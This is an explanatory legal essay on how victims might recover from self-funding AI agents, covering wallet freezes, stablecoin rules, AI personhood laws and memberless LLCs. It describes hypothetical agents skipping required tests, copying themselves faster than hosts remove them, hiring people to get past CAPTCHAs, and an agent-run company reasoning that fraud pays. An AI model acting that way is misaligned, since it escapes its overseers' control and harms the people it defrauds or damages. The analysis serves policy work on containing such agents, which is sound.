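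The court's ruling covered the code of the pools, not the coins inside them, and it listed money among the things people can obviously own. A wallet's private key also lets its holder exclude others, which no one could do with the pool contracts. If the agent put its $30,000 into an unchangeable contract that released the money after five years, the coins would still have an owner and the victim could still have a claim to them, but no judge could speed up the release.

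The court interpreted one word in a sanctions law and invited Congress to update that law. Its decision doesn't settle what a victim can seize after an accident.

### Suing the property instead of the owner

Courts have long been able to act against property when its owner is absent or unknown. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, "against the thing", and the best-known examples involve ships. After a collision, the victim may have a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the ship and survives its sale. The court can act only if the claim is of the right kind and an officer can arrest the ship within the court's territory. If the owner doesn't put up security, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

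In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision that was the fault of a pilot the law required it to take. The victim could recover from the ship even though its owner had not chosen the pilot. The same rule would work well for the website agent, because the victim would not have to show that the deployer was careless.

However, a ship both causes the damage and is worth a lot of money. An agent's program may be worth almost nothing, since anyone with the files can copy it, and the wallet that holds the money didn't cause the damage. A legislature could still give victims a lien on the wallet. Qu and colleagues make a similar proposal, to attach enforceable obligations to an agent's "asset layer", including the power to freeze or seize its funds. The lien would need an exception for honest suppliers, or a host that the agent had paid $12 might have to give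 it back. It would also need a fast procedure, because the agent can move its coins in seconds.

Civil forfeiture lets a government sue property connected with a crime, with the property itself named as the defendant. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from two US Treasury agencies, cites *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, a case about the suspected proceeds of investment fraud. The government has to connect the property to an offence and notify possible owners, who can contest the claim or show that they were innocent. If nobody comes forward, the court can decide by default. Reaching a default decision took nearly 15 months in a smaller Wisconsin case over more than $5.5 million in stablecoins.

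Forfeiture wouldn't help after the hypothetical accident, because carelessly installing an update isn't a crime. Even if the agent had broken into a database and sold the contents, the government might struggle to prove a crime that requires a guilty mind when no human knew what the agent was doing. Forfeited money also goes to the government first, although the Justice Department can pass it on to victims.

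Under American unclaimed-property laws, a business that holds money for an owner who has been silent for some years, often three to five, must hand it to the state, which keeps it for the owner. These laws only work if there is a holder who can report the money. An exchange can report the coins in a customer's account, but if only the agent has the key, no business is holding the money. Even if the money reached the state, the state would keep it for the missing deployer, not for the company that lost its records.

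### Enforcing a judgment in variant C

The victim in variant C would start by finding the wallet. The customer whose site the agent was updating knows the address that received its payment, and the blockchain shows that this address holds $7,500. Transfers between the copies might reveal the other three wallets, though the victim would still have to show that they belong to the same agent.

The victim would then want to freeze the money before the agent spent it. This is easier for someone whose coins were stolen, because they can claim those particular coins. The company that lost its records is an ordinary creditor with no special right to anything in the wallet. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts can't generally freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to secure a future award of damages. The company would have to rely on a state's rules for attaching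 property before judgment. English courts are more willing to freeze assets in an ordinary damages claim, and can do so against "persons unknown".

Next, the victim has to notify a defendant whose name and address nobody knows. In 2022, a New York court let the cryptocurrency company LCX notify unknown hackers by sending their wallet a token that linked to the court papers. A similar token sent to the agent's wallet might reach the deployer, if the deployer still checks the wallet. If nobody responds, the court might enter a default judgment, provided it accepts that it has jurisdiction. English judges have generally treated cryptocurrency as located where its owner lives or is based, which doesn't help when the owner is unknown.

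How a judgment is enforced depends on the type of coin. A stablecoin's issuer usually controls the smart contract that records who holds what. FinCEN and OFAC explain that an issuer may be able to block an address from using the coin, and that some issuers can "burn" coins (remove them from circulation) and issue equivalent coins to a victim. The issuer doesn't need the agent's key to do this. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* notes that the main American stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins even in wallets that people hold themselves and when the holder has no relationship with the issuer.

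Bitcoin has no issuer. A court can declare that the victim owns the agent's bitcoins, but nobody can move them without the private key. The court could order a host to preserve the contents of the agent's server, and a court officer might find the key there. This would fail if the key was in sealed hardware or the agent had stored it elsewhere. A judge could also jail a person who kept a copy of the key and refused to use it, but only after somebody had identified that person.

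| | Issuer-controlled stablecoin | Cryptocurrency without an issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the balance | Public blockchain | Usually a public blockchain |
| Freezing it | The issuer blocks the address | Possible only if the coins reach an exchange or other custodian |
| Paying the victim | The issuer burns the coins and issues new ones | Somebody signs with the agent's key |
| Who receives the order | The issuer | A host, an exchange or anyone with the key |

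Even when an agent holds a stablecoin, the GENIUS Act may help an accident victim less than it appears to. The Act requires an issuer to obey a "lawful order", which U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* defines as a final and valid order "issued or promulgated under Federal law" by a competent court or authorised federal agency. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives the example of a seizure warrant, which only the government can get. The victim's negligence claim would normally arise under state law. A state court may be able to use its ordinary powers to order an American issuer to act, but it is uncertain whether the Act would require the issuer to obey that order.

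The order must also identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity". A list of four addresses should be specific enough, but "every wallet this agent controls" probably wouldn't be. The law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) suggests that the standard may protect issuers from liability. The standard also means that the victim must ask for another order whenever the agent moves its money.

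The victim might end up with $7,500, or 1.5 percent of its loss. Even the full $30,000 might not cover the lawyers' fees. Freezing the money could matter more than collecting it, because each copy spends about $22.50 a day. A copy that can't use its wallet has to stop unless it starts taking payments at a new address before its next bill is due.

### What suppliers can refuse and what they must check

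A self-funding agent depends on gatekeepers, businesses that can refuse it a service it needs. They usually need no court order, because their contracts let them close an account for breaking the rules. A host can switch off the agent's server, and a model provider can reject its calls. The model provider may also be better placed to notice trouble, because it receives the text the agent sends. However, if the agent bought access through a reseller, the provider might know only who the reseller is. If the agent runs published weights on a rented machine, there is no model provider to refuse it.

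Exchanges have the strictest duties to identify customers. American exchanges generally count as money services businesses, so they must run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions. In the European Union, exchanges need a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, and a separate regulation requires them to collect information about the sender and recipient of each transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet outside the exchange, the exchange must check whether the customer controls that wallet. From July 2027, EU law will also ban anonymous accounts. An agent can't pass these checks by itself, but it can avoid exchanges if its customers pay in a stablecoin that its suppliers accept.

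Stablecoin issuers matter so much because they can reach money that never passes through an exchange, but the proposed American rule wouldn't make them look for it. FinCEN and OFAC distinguish the primary market, where an issuer deals directly with a customer, from the secondary market, where other people transfer the coins among themselves. The website agent's payments are all in the secondary market. Orrick explains that some duties, including customer checks, would cover only the primary market. According to the law firm Sidley, issuers also wouldn't have to monitor secondary transactions or report suspicious ones. In both markets, they would have to be able to block illegal transactions and obey lawful orders. Circle could therefore go years without learning that the agent existed, even though it had the power to freeze the agent's wallet.

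These rules are only partly in place. Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that the Act and the national bank regulator's main rule take effect on 18 January 2027, after which issuing a payment stablecoin without authorisation will be illegal. But Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the money-laundering, sanctions and customer-identification rules as proposals in November. FinCEN and OFAC's proposal would take effect a year after they issue a final version, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

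Foreign issuers whose coins trade in the United States would also need the same ability to freeze and burn them, according to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet on the bill. From July 2028, American exchanges and similar businesses may not deal in coins that don't comply. The EU's regulation focuses more on whether holders can get their money back. The issuer of a token tied to a single official currency must be a bank or a licensed electronic-money institution and redeem the token at face value.

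Hosts and model providers have much lighter duties. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve sanctioned people, but it doesn't require hosts and model providers to identify every customer the way a bank does. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. This gives hosts a reason to act on complaints, but not to search for abandoned agents.

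A card company can refuse a merchant, but nobody can exclude a program from an open protocol such as x402. Companies that process x402 payments can still refuse some of them, and the operators who add transactions to a blockchain can leave some out. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, some Ethereum operators left out its transactions, but they still went through, more slowly, because other operators included them.

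Qu and colleagues want governments to rely less on punishment after the event and more on shaping the environment agents operate in. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation more expensive, and using CAPTCHAs or human approval to tell people from programs in sensitive settings. Barriers like these already gave sami a great deal of trouble. They may be less effective against an agent that can afford to hire people, and Qu and colleagues note that agents can already do so through the website RentaHuman.

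### When copies appear faster than hosts remove them

Switching off one server stops a Level 2 agent but not a Level 3 agent, which can copy itself to new machines. For these agents, Qu and colleagues propose a condition for survival:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts and others remove them. Qu and colleagues call the resulting family of copies a lineage. It can last for years even if no single copy does.

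Suppose each of the four copies in variant C produces a new copy every 20 days on average (a rate of 0.05 per day) and survives for 25 days on average (a takedown rate of 0.04 per day). The lineage then grows by about 1 percent a day, and the expected number of copies after 100 days is about 11. If hosts respond faster and cut the average life of a copy to about 17 days, the takedown rate rises to 0.06 and the lineage shrinks by about 1 percent a day, which leaves an expected 1.5 copies or so after 100 days.

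The condition describes averages, so a small lineage can die out by chance even when the condition holds. If takedowns and new copies occur independently at the first pair of rates, the probability that a lineage starting with four copies eventually disappears is (0.04/0.05)⁴, or 41 percent. For a lineage starting with 20 copies, it is about 1 percent. Hosts are therefore much more likely to eliminate a lineage if they act while it is small.

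Hosts can also benefit when takedowns are not independent. If all four copies rent from the same company or call the same model, a single decision by that company or the model's provider could stop them all in an afternoon, however quickly they normally multiply.

If each new copy also costs $300 to set up, four copies multiplying at this rate would spend $60 a day, twice the agent's $30 daily surplus, and the rest would come out of its reserve. If a stablecoin issuer froze the $30,000 reserve but customers kept paying at new addresses, the surplus alone could fund only one new copy every ten days, or 0.025 per copy per day, which is below the takedown rate of 0.04. Freezing the money can therefore make takedowns outpace copying even if no host acts faster.

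The number of customers also limits the lineage's growth, because an agent can copy itself much faster than it can find people who want their websites maintained. The four copies spend $12 a day on servers, or $3 each. If the lineage grew without gaining customers or work, ten more servers would use up the $30 surplus.

### The cost of control and what it can achieve

Measures that hinder ownerless agents also affect people. The plaintiffs in *Van Loon* wanted privacy for ordinary reasons. Tyler Almeida donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would target him if they could trace the gift. Kevin Vitale turned to Tornado Cash after somebody linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. The Fifth Circuit noted that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to services like Tornado Cash in 2022 had ties to money laundering. That is a large share, but most of the funds had no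 such ties. Requiring every host and model provider to identify its customers would create more records for criminals to steal, and would exclude some people who lack suitable documents.

An issuer can also freeze the wrong person's money. Anyone can send coins to a public address without the owner's consent, so a payment from a suspect wallet doesn't prove that the recipient did anything wrong. If an issuer blocked every address that had received money from the website agent, it would freeze the agent's suppliers too. The GENIUS Act's requirements for a specific order and a right of review are good protection against this, but they also give an agent time to move its money.

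Competition could also suffer. Identity checks cost a large cloud company much less per customer than a small one. A model provider that sells its own website-maintenance service might cut off a competing agent and cite safety as the reason. Requiring providers to explain cutoffs and allow appeals would reduce this risk, but an agent whose deployer has disappeared may have nobody to appeal on its behalf.

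Xu objects more fundamentally to making agents depend on human intermediaries. *The Agent Economy* argues that agents should hold money and buy services directly, because people can't oversee millions of them individually. Instead of courts, Xu relies partly on smart contracts that hold a payment and release it when the work is done. These could protect the website agent's customers, but the company that lost its records had no contract with the agent, so no payment would be held for it.

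Qu and colleagues doubt that controls can eliminate self-sovereign agents. They argue that copies can spread across companies and countries, so central control can only make such agents less common, and that even a few could do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did. This is a good reason not to expect gatekeepers to solve the whole problem, but making such agents less common would still help a good deal. If half as many website agents operate and the remaining ones are no more dangerous, there will be half as many accidents.

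Controls can also stop an agent indirectly by raising its costs. The website agent would no longer break even if avoiding identity checks raised its costs from $90 to more than $120 a day. If they reached $150 a day, it would lose $30 a day, but a $30,000 reserve could keep it running for another 1,000 days.

Strict controls first remove agents that use ordinary hosts and freezable stablecoins, so the agents that remain may well be more dangerous than those that stop. The controls favour agents that use hosts that ask few questions and coins with no issuer. That could reduce accidents but leave the victims of those that still happen with less chance of recovering anything. Regulators who want agents to keep their money where a court can reach it therefore have a reason to freeze wallets sparingly and to let agents with a responsible owner keep using mainstream services.

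## Whether the agent itself should be a legal person

Much of the trouble in collecting from an agent's wallet is finding out who owns the coins. A legislature could avoid this by making the agent a legal person. The website agent would then own its $30,000, and a victim could sue it directly. No country appears to have done this for any AI system. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the government never released documents to support this, and it was probably a publicity stunt.

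### A bundle of separate powers

A company can own property and defend a lawsuit without having feelings, so legal personality doesn't depend on consciousness. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) distinguishes moral status, which concerns what people owe to an entity, from legal agency, which concerns how the law organises responsibility. Companies have only legal agency, while animals in most countries have at most moral status. A legislature could therefore let victims sue an AI agent without deciding whether it has experiences or deserves anything like human rights.

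Under the traditional definition, which Liebman takes from a 1909 book by John Chipman Gray, anything with legal rights or duties is a person. The legal scholar Visa Kurki objects that this definition doesn't fit the law well. For example, animal cruelty laws arguably give animals rights, yet courts don't treat animals as persons. Kurki instead describes legal personality as a bundle of rights, duties and powers, none of which is essential. A baby can own property and, through a guardian, sue someone who injures it, but people the baby injures generally can't sue it.

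Four parts of the bundle matter most for the website agent.

| Power | Effect on the agent | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The coins belong to the agent, not its deployer | A victim needn't find the deployer to establish who owns them |
| Contracting | The agent is a party to its maintenance contracts | Customers know whom they have a contract with, even in variant C |
| Being sued | A court can enter judgment against the agent | A victim has a defendant |
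| Suing | The agent can pursue customers who don't pay | There may be more money in the wallet for victims |

A legislature could grant some of these without the others, but not every combination would work. A law that let victims sue the agent would also have to let it own its coins, because victims couldn't collect damages from something that can't own money. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, similarly argue that agents would need assets in their own names that a court could seize.

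None of this requires giving agents political rights. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" with votes, but accepts that a narrow status meant to impose liability would have quite different effects.

### The practical argument

Qu and colleagues describe the motive for giving an agent a legal identity as pragmatic, not moral. Compensation, audits and orders to stop all need a stable target. They consider a limited-purpose personality, modelled on that of companies, under which courts could fine an agent and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

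- A court can order compensation only from a defendant that the law recognises.
- Victims sometimes cannot find a human or company to sue, or cannot fairly blame the one they find.
- The agent has money.
- Therefore, the law should let victims sue the agent.

Courts can sometimes proceed against property, such as a ship, so the premise about defendants is slightly too strong. But they couldn't do so on the victim's ordinary negligence claim.

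In variant A the deployer is a solvent firm that the victim can find. It is debatable whether it would be fair to blame the firm, because nobody there told the agent to skip the test. But the firm chose to launch the agent, and the company that lost its records had no say in that. If one of them has to bear the loss, it seems fairer for the firm to bear it. That is an argument for strict liability, which wouldn't require the agent to be a legal person.

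Giving the agent legal personality could help the victim in variant A by making the firm vicariously liable. At present software owes no duties, so the firm can't be vicariously liable for its mistakes. If the law made the agent a person with a duty of care, skipping the test would be a wrong, and a court could hold the firm liable without proof that anyone there was careless. The firm would probably argue that the agent was an independent contractor, so a legislature that wanted this result would have to rule out that defence.

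In variant B the victim can find the deployer and may well be able to prove it was at fault, but the deployer is bankrupt. Making the agent a legal person would change who gets the money in its wallet. If the firm owns the coins, the victim has to share them with the firm's other creditors and might receive only $10,000. If the agent owns them, those creditors have no direct claim, and the victim could receive up to $30,000. The extra $20,000 comes from the other creditors, who might reasonably object that the firm's money started the agent. The agent's own suppliers may also have unpaid bills, which could reduce the victim's share.

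Only variant C clearly meets the premise that no human defendant is available. A paper by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cited by Brensing, uses the term "orphan AI" for an AI whose principal has disappeared, and the term fits this case well. But the copy that installed the update holds only $7,500, and the legislature would have to decide whether the four copies are one person or four. A judgment against the agent also wouldn't move coins that only the agent can reach.

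Making the agent a legal person would at least give the victim someone to notify. Unlike a pile of abandoned money, an agent can read the claim, hire a lawyer and send a payment. How much this helps depends on whether the agent has a reason to pay. If it ignores the claim, the victim is left with a default judgment, which a court might already grant against the unknown owner of the coins.

### Personality as a shield

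The most common objection is that deployers would use the agent's legal personality to escape liability. If the agent were the only defendant in variant A, the victim would recover at most $30,000, even though the firm could have paid $500,000 for the accident. The victim would recover less if the firm had kept the wallet nearly empty.

This fear helped to defeat the best-known official suggestion. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, as a long-term possibility, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding and didn't define the status in any detail.

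The reception was largely hostile. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had argued in 2017 that companies would use artificial persons to shift responsibility away from themselves, and Brensing thinks this concern contributed to the proposal's rejection. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

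Supporters of legal personality can answer that it need not shield the deployer from liability. Shareholders have limited liability because legislatures chose to grant it, and a law could make the agent liable in addition to its deployer. In variant A, $30,000 would then come from the wallet and the remaining $470,000 from the firm, which would itself be liable. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on legislators resisting pressure from companies that would prefer the shield.

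Qu and colleagues accept the objection to full personhood. Their compromise, which they call "remedial rather than exculpatory", combines duties enforceable against the agent's assets with residual liability for those who enable the agent or benefit from it. This would work well in variant A. In variant B, it would provide more money for the victim only if someone other than the bankrupt firm had enabled the agent or profited from it. In variant C, the victim could claim the wallet and look for anyone who had been collecting the agent's surplus.

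The compromise needs clearer limits on who counts as enabling or benefiting from the agent, because a host and a model provider both enable it in some sense, and every satisfied customer benefits from it. The compromise also doesn't really need the agent to be a person, since a lien on the wallet would work without changing the agent's legal status.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law developed another way to attach liability to a fund. It treated enslaved people as property, so a slave could own nothing and creditors could not sue him. But an owner could let a slave manage and trade with a fund, called a *peculium*, which still belonged to the owner. A creditor who had dealt with the slave could sue the owner, but normally only for up to the value of the fund plus anything the owner had gained from the transaction. An owner who had authorised the transaction was liable in full.

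Ugo Pagallo and other legal scholars have suggested a "digital peculium" for robots and software. The deployer would set aside a fund for the agent's dealings, and customers could recover from that fund but not from the deployer's other property. The agent wouldn't have to be a legal person. Roman courts treated money that the owner had dishonestly taken out of a peculium as still part of it. The same rule would be useful against developers who empty an agent's wallet when a claim is coming.

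However, the peculium mainly limited liability for contracts, and the company that lost its records had no contract with the agent. This matters because a customer, unlike a stranger, can ask how much is in the fund before hiring the agent, then demand a lower price or go elsewhere.

When a slave damaged a stranger's property, Roman law usually let the owner choose between paying the full damages and handing the slave over to the victim. An owner who knew about the act and could have prevented it had to pay. Handing over a human being was appalling, but handing over a program raises no such problem if the program has no interests. The firm in variant A would prefer to surrender the agent. The victim would get the $30,000 wallet and a business that makes $30 a day in profit, so recovering the other $470,000 would take about 43 years.

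Both Roman rules also depend on finding the owner. The peculium could help customers in variant A, but nobody in variant C.

### Poor defendants, prison and narrower tools

Making the agent a legal person gives victims a second party to sue, but this helps them little if the agent has no money. The usual reply is that the law could require insurance or a bond as a condition of legal personality, as Qu and colleagues suggest. But if an agent becomes a person only when its deployer registers it and posts a bond, the anonymous deployer in variant C will not register. If every sufficiently autonomous agent becomes a person automatically, the agent in variant C does too, but without a bond. The requirement would therefore provide money mainly where the victim already has a deployer to sue.

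Another objection is that a court can't imprison software. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the law deters companies through the people in them, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An agent without a human sponsor has no such people to deter. AI Frontiers argues that a judge could instead punish the agent by taking its money or barring it from buying computing time, since it needs both to pursue its goals. This might work on some agents, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

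Blame raises a different difficulty. A court that finds a person careless also tells the victim and the public that the person did wrong and should have known better. It is hard to see what that would mean for a program that the host will delete tomorrow. This may not matter much to the company that lost its records, since it wants its $500,000. It would matter more to the family of someone an agent had killed, particularly if a judgment against the agent helped the deployer avoid scrutiny.

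Perhaps the strongest objection to making the agent a legal person is that narrower tools are available. California already prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, without making the system a person. Strict liability would let the victim in variant A recover in full. Compulsory insurance bought at launch would pay in variant B, and a compensation fund could pay in variant C. AI Frontiers opposes bans on AI legal personality but argues that today's large language models probably shouldn't receive it, partly because existing law can already assign liability for the harm they cause.

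Legal personality would still do some things that these tools don't. It would give the agent's customers a party to their contracts after the deployer had vanished, and it would let the agent renew an insurance policy in its own name. These advantages may become important if many agents outlive their deployers, but hardly anyone has that problem at present.

### The precautionary case

Brensing argues that governments should prepare a limited form of legal personality before self-funding agents are common. Nobody can be sure whether a future AI system has interests. Recognising one that has none would waste money and complicate the law, but the greater risk is refusing to recognise one that does, which could cause serious suffering. A powerful system with no place in human institutions might also turn against people.

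The comparison supports legal personality less than it seems to. If an agent can suffer, letting people sue it doesn't protect it, and Brensing's proposal deliberately leaves moral status aside. A law against cruelty to AI systems would address the suffering more directly. The argument about dangerous systems is more relevant, but caution is also a reason not to let them own property. AI Frontiers notes that a powerful AI could use ownership and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though it might be able to do this without legal status.

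Brensing regards limited legal personality as reversible because a legislature could grant it conditionally and withdraw it later. He concedes that withdrawal would be disruptive once an agent had contracts and property. For example, the website agent's customers would need to know who now owed them the work they had paid for. To keep people accountable, he would have the agent act through a subsidiary of a holding company, whose human controller could veto its decisions or shut it down. This arrangement might work for the firm in variant A, but an anonymous deployer who wanted no connection with the agent would have no reason to set it up.

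Baeyaert's 2025 proposal, as Brensing summarises it, is more cautious. It would recognise AI systems only in certain high-risk fields and keep ultimate responsibility with humans. Brensing thinks this stops short of a lasting institutional structure, but an advantage of the restriction is that legislators would have to show that recognition solved a problem in a particular field before granting it. Maintaining small businesses' websites probably wouldn't count as high-risk. A rule that humans remain ultimately responsible also can't help the victim in variant C, who can't find the human.

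### American laws against AI personality

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and describes four as enacted bans, but the four laws have different effects.

| State | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the purpose of interpreting state statutes | Law since 2023 |
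| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and many other nonhuman things | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, then apparently failed |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and property, and make people responsible for harm | In a House committee when last reported |

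Liebman explains that North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to AI, and even to corporations, but that legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition, so the law isn't strictly a ban. Tennessee's law also works by definition, and a later Tennessee statute could presumably use a different definition for a particular purpose. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy lists Tennessee's law as Public Chapter 781, and Orrick dates it to 23 April 2026.

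Idaho and Utah go further, but according to AI Frontiers even their laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already lacked legal personality. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising it on their own initiative. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the state measures for having no expiry date and no procedure for scientific review. Legislatures can still repeal the measures but are not obliged to reconsider them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

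The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill presented it as a way to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI, and the House passed it by 94 votes to 2. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had passed almost no AI regulation and that the sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas.

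Ohio's bill is the most relevant to self-funding agents because it covers both their money and the harm they do. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from owning or controlling any property, including digital assets, and would attribute its assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm, and any attempt to hold the AI itself liable would be void.

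According to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, the trade group TechNet called the liability provisions of House Bill 469 an existential risk for developers, while the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed them for closing a loophole that companies could exploit. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. If the bill doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

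### Whether a ban hurts the victim in variant C

A simple ban like Idaho's changes little for the victim in variant C, because the victim couldn't sue the agent before the ban either. The ban removes the chance that a judge might one day allow such a suit, but that chance was never worth much with so little money in the wallets.

The ban could do more damage if courts read it broadly. Under Gray's definition, anything with a legal duty is a person, so Idaho's law might prevent even a narrow rule that made agents answer claims. Under Kurki's theory, a single duty isn't enough to make something a person, so the rule could stand. A claim against the wallet alone should be safer, because it treats the coins as property. But Liebman lists ships among the law's nonhuman persons, so legislators copying the rules for ships would be wise to say they were not granting personhood.

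Ohio's bill would help the victim by defeating any argument that the coins belong to the agent or to nobody. That would make it easier to ask a court for the wallet, even while the deployer remained unknown. But the bill might create a new dispute over who owns the coins, since the developer, deployer and operator may be three different people.

The bill might also give the victim a defendant it could find. The small business had hired the agent to update its website, so on a literal reading it is a "user" that "employed the AI". *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an official summary for legislators, also describes the bill as making users liable. The provision doesn't mention carelessness, but a court might still require some fault because another section treats poor supervision as possible negligence. If the court didn't, a business that paid a few dollars a day for website maintenance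 could owe a stranger $500,000.

That would be harsh on a customer who didn't know the agent had skipped tests. It would also give customers a strong reason to ask who deployed an agent, and whether it is insured, before they hire it. An agent with an anonymous deployer would then have much more difficulty earning the $90 a day it needs to keep running.

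## Companies run by AI agents

A ban on legal personhood for AI doesn't stop anyone from putting an agent in charge of a company, which is already a legal person. The company would own the wallet, sign contracts and defend lawsuits, while the agent made the decisions. Ohio's bill is unusual because it would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

Many company forms require a human in some role. Every English company must have at least one human director, and all directors of a Delaware corporation must be human. An agent can do most of the work in such a company, but there is still a person who can overrule it and whom a court can question. For self-funding agents, it therefore matters whether the law allows a company to continue after its last human leaves.

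### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the last human can. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form that protects its owners, called members, from the company's debts and doesn't need a board of directors. The members sign an operating agreement, a contract that can arrange the company's management in almost any way they like. For the website agent, the method would work like this:

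1. The deployer registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The deployer adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to act as the agent's program decides. If the program accepts a customer or approves a bill, the company has done so.
3. The deployer transfers the program and the money in the wallet to the company.
4. The deployer resigns, leaving a company that has no members but still has instructions.

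The agent itself still has no legal status, but it can use the LLC's to own coins, make contracts and sue customers who don't pay. The arrangement also helps people with claims against the LLC, which has to name somebody in its state who will accept court papers. The company that lost its records would therefore know whom to sue and where to send the claim. It would still have to persuade a court that the agent's decision to skip a test counts as carelessness by the LLC. The operating agreement would help, since it makes the agent's decisions the LLC's own.

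The obvious objection is that LLC statutes are written for companies that have members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Delaware also dissolves an LLC that loses its last member unless somebody acts to continue it. Bayern replies that the uniform act lists the rules an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them, so an agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without members.

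This reading follows the text closely, but the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, including a sole member. Once the last member has gone, it is debatable whether any agreement remains to override the 90-day rule or to bind the company to the program. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects Bayern's interpretation and argues that the LLC statutes don't allow an AI system to take over a company in this way. A judge who found the text unclear would probably ask what the legislature intended, and the legislature is unlikely to have intended this.

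Bayern's fallback avoids leaving an LLC without members. The deployer sets up two LLCs that are both bound to follow the program, makes each a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then has a legal person as its member, and no human belongs to either. A simpler alternative keeps one human member with a tiny stake and no vote. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern argues that courts find it harder to undo a company that complies with the statute than is supposed by critics who expect judges to block such arrangements. He adds that the method has to work in only one jurisdiction, since companies can usually do business outside the place where they register.

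No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so nobody knows whether Bayern is right. The practical obstacles may be greater than the legal ones. A company has to file reports and pay fees, or the state will eventually dissolve it. An agent could hire a filing service to do this, but a bank would want to know which human controls the company before opening an account.

If Bayern is wrong and the company dissolves, somebody is supposed to collect its assets and pay its creditors. That might be better for the accident victim than dealing with a company that nobody runs. But a person appointed to wind up the company couldn't move its coins without the agent's key.

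### LoPucki's warning about crime

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts much of Bayern's legal analysis but finds the result alarming. His article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. Replacing people with software can save any business wages, but it also removes the threat of prison for a criminal one.

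Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of being detected. A person who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison counts this risk as a cost of $100,000 and declines. The website agent, with $30,000 in its wallet, could lose at most that amount plus the $50,000 from the fraud. Its average loss would be at most $8,000, so if it cared only about money, it would commit the fraud.

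A company also gives the agent a respectable identity. Suppliers and landlords often deal with companies whose owners they have never met, so the agent could trade, rent premises and save money without anyone realising that no human was in charge.

LoPucki doubts that governments could control such companies. He argues that software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, so closing the loophole in one American statute would achieve little. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. A company can also move its registration quickly, and governments compete for registrations because these bring in fees and work for local lawyers. A government that banned algorithmic control would lose this business to one that didn't, and the companies would keep operating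 much as before.

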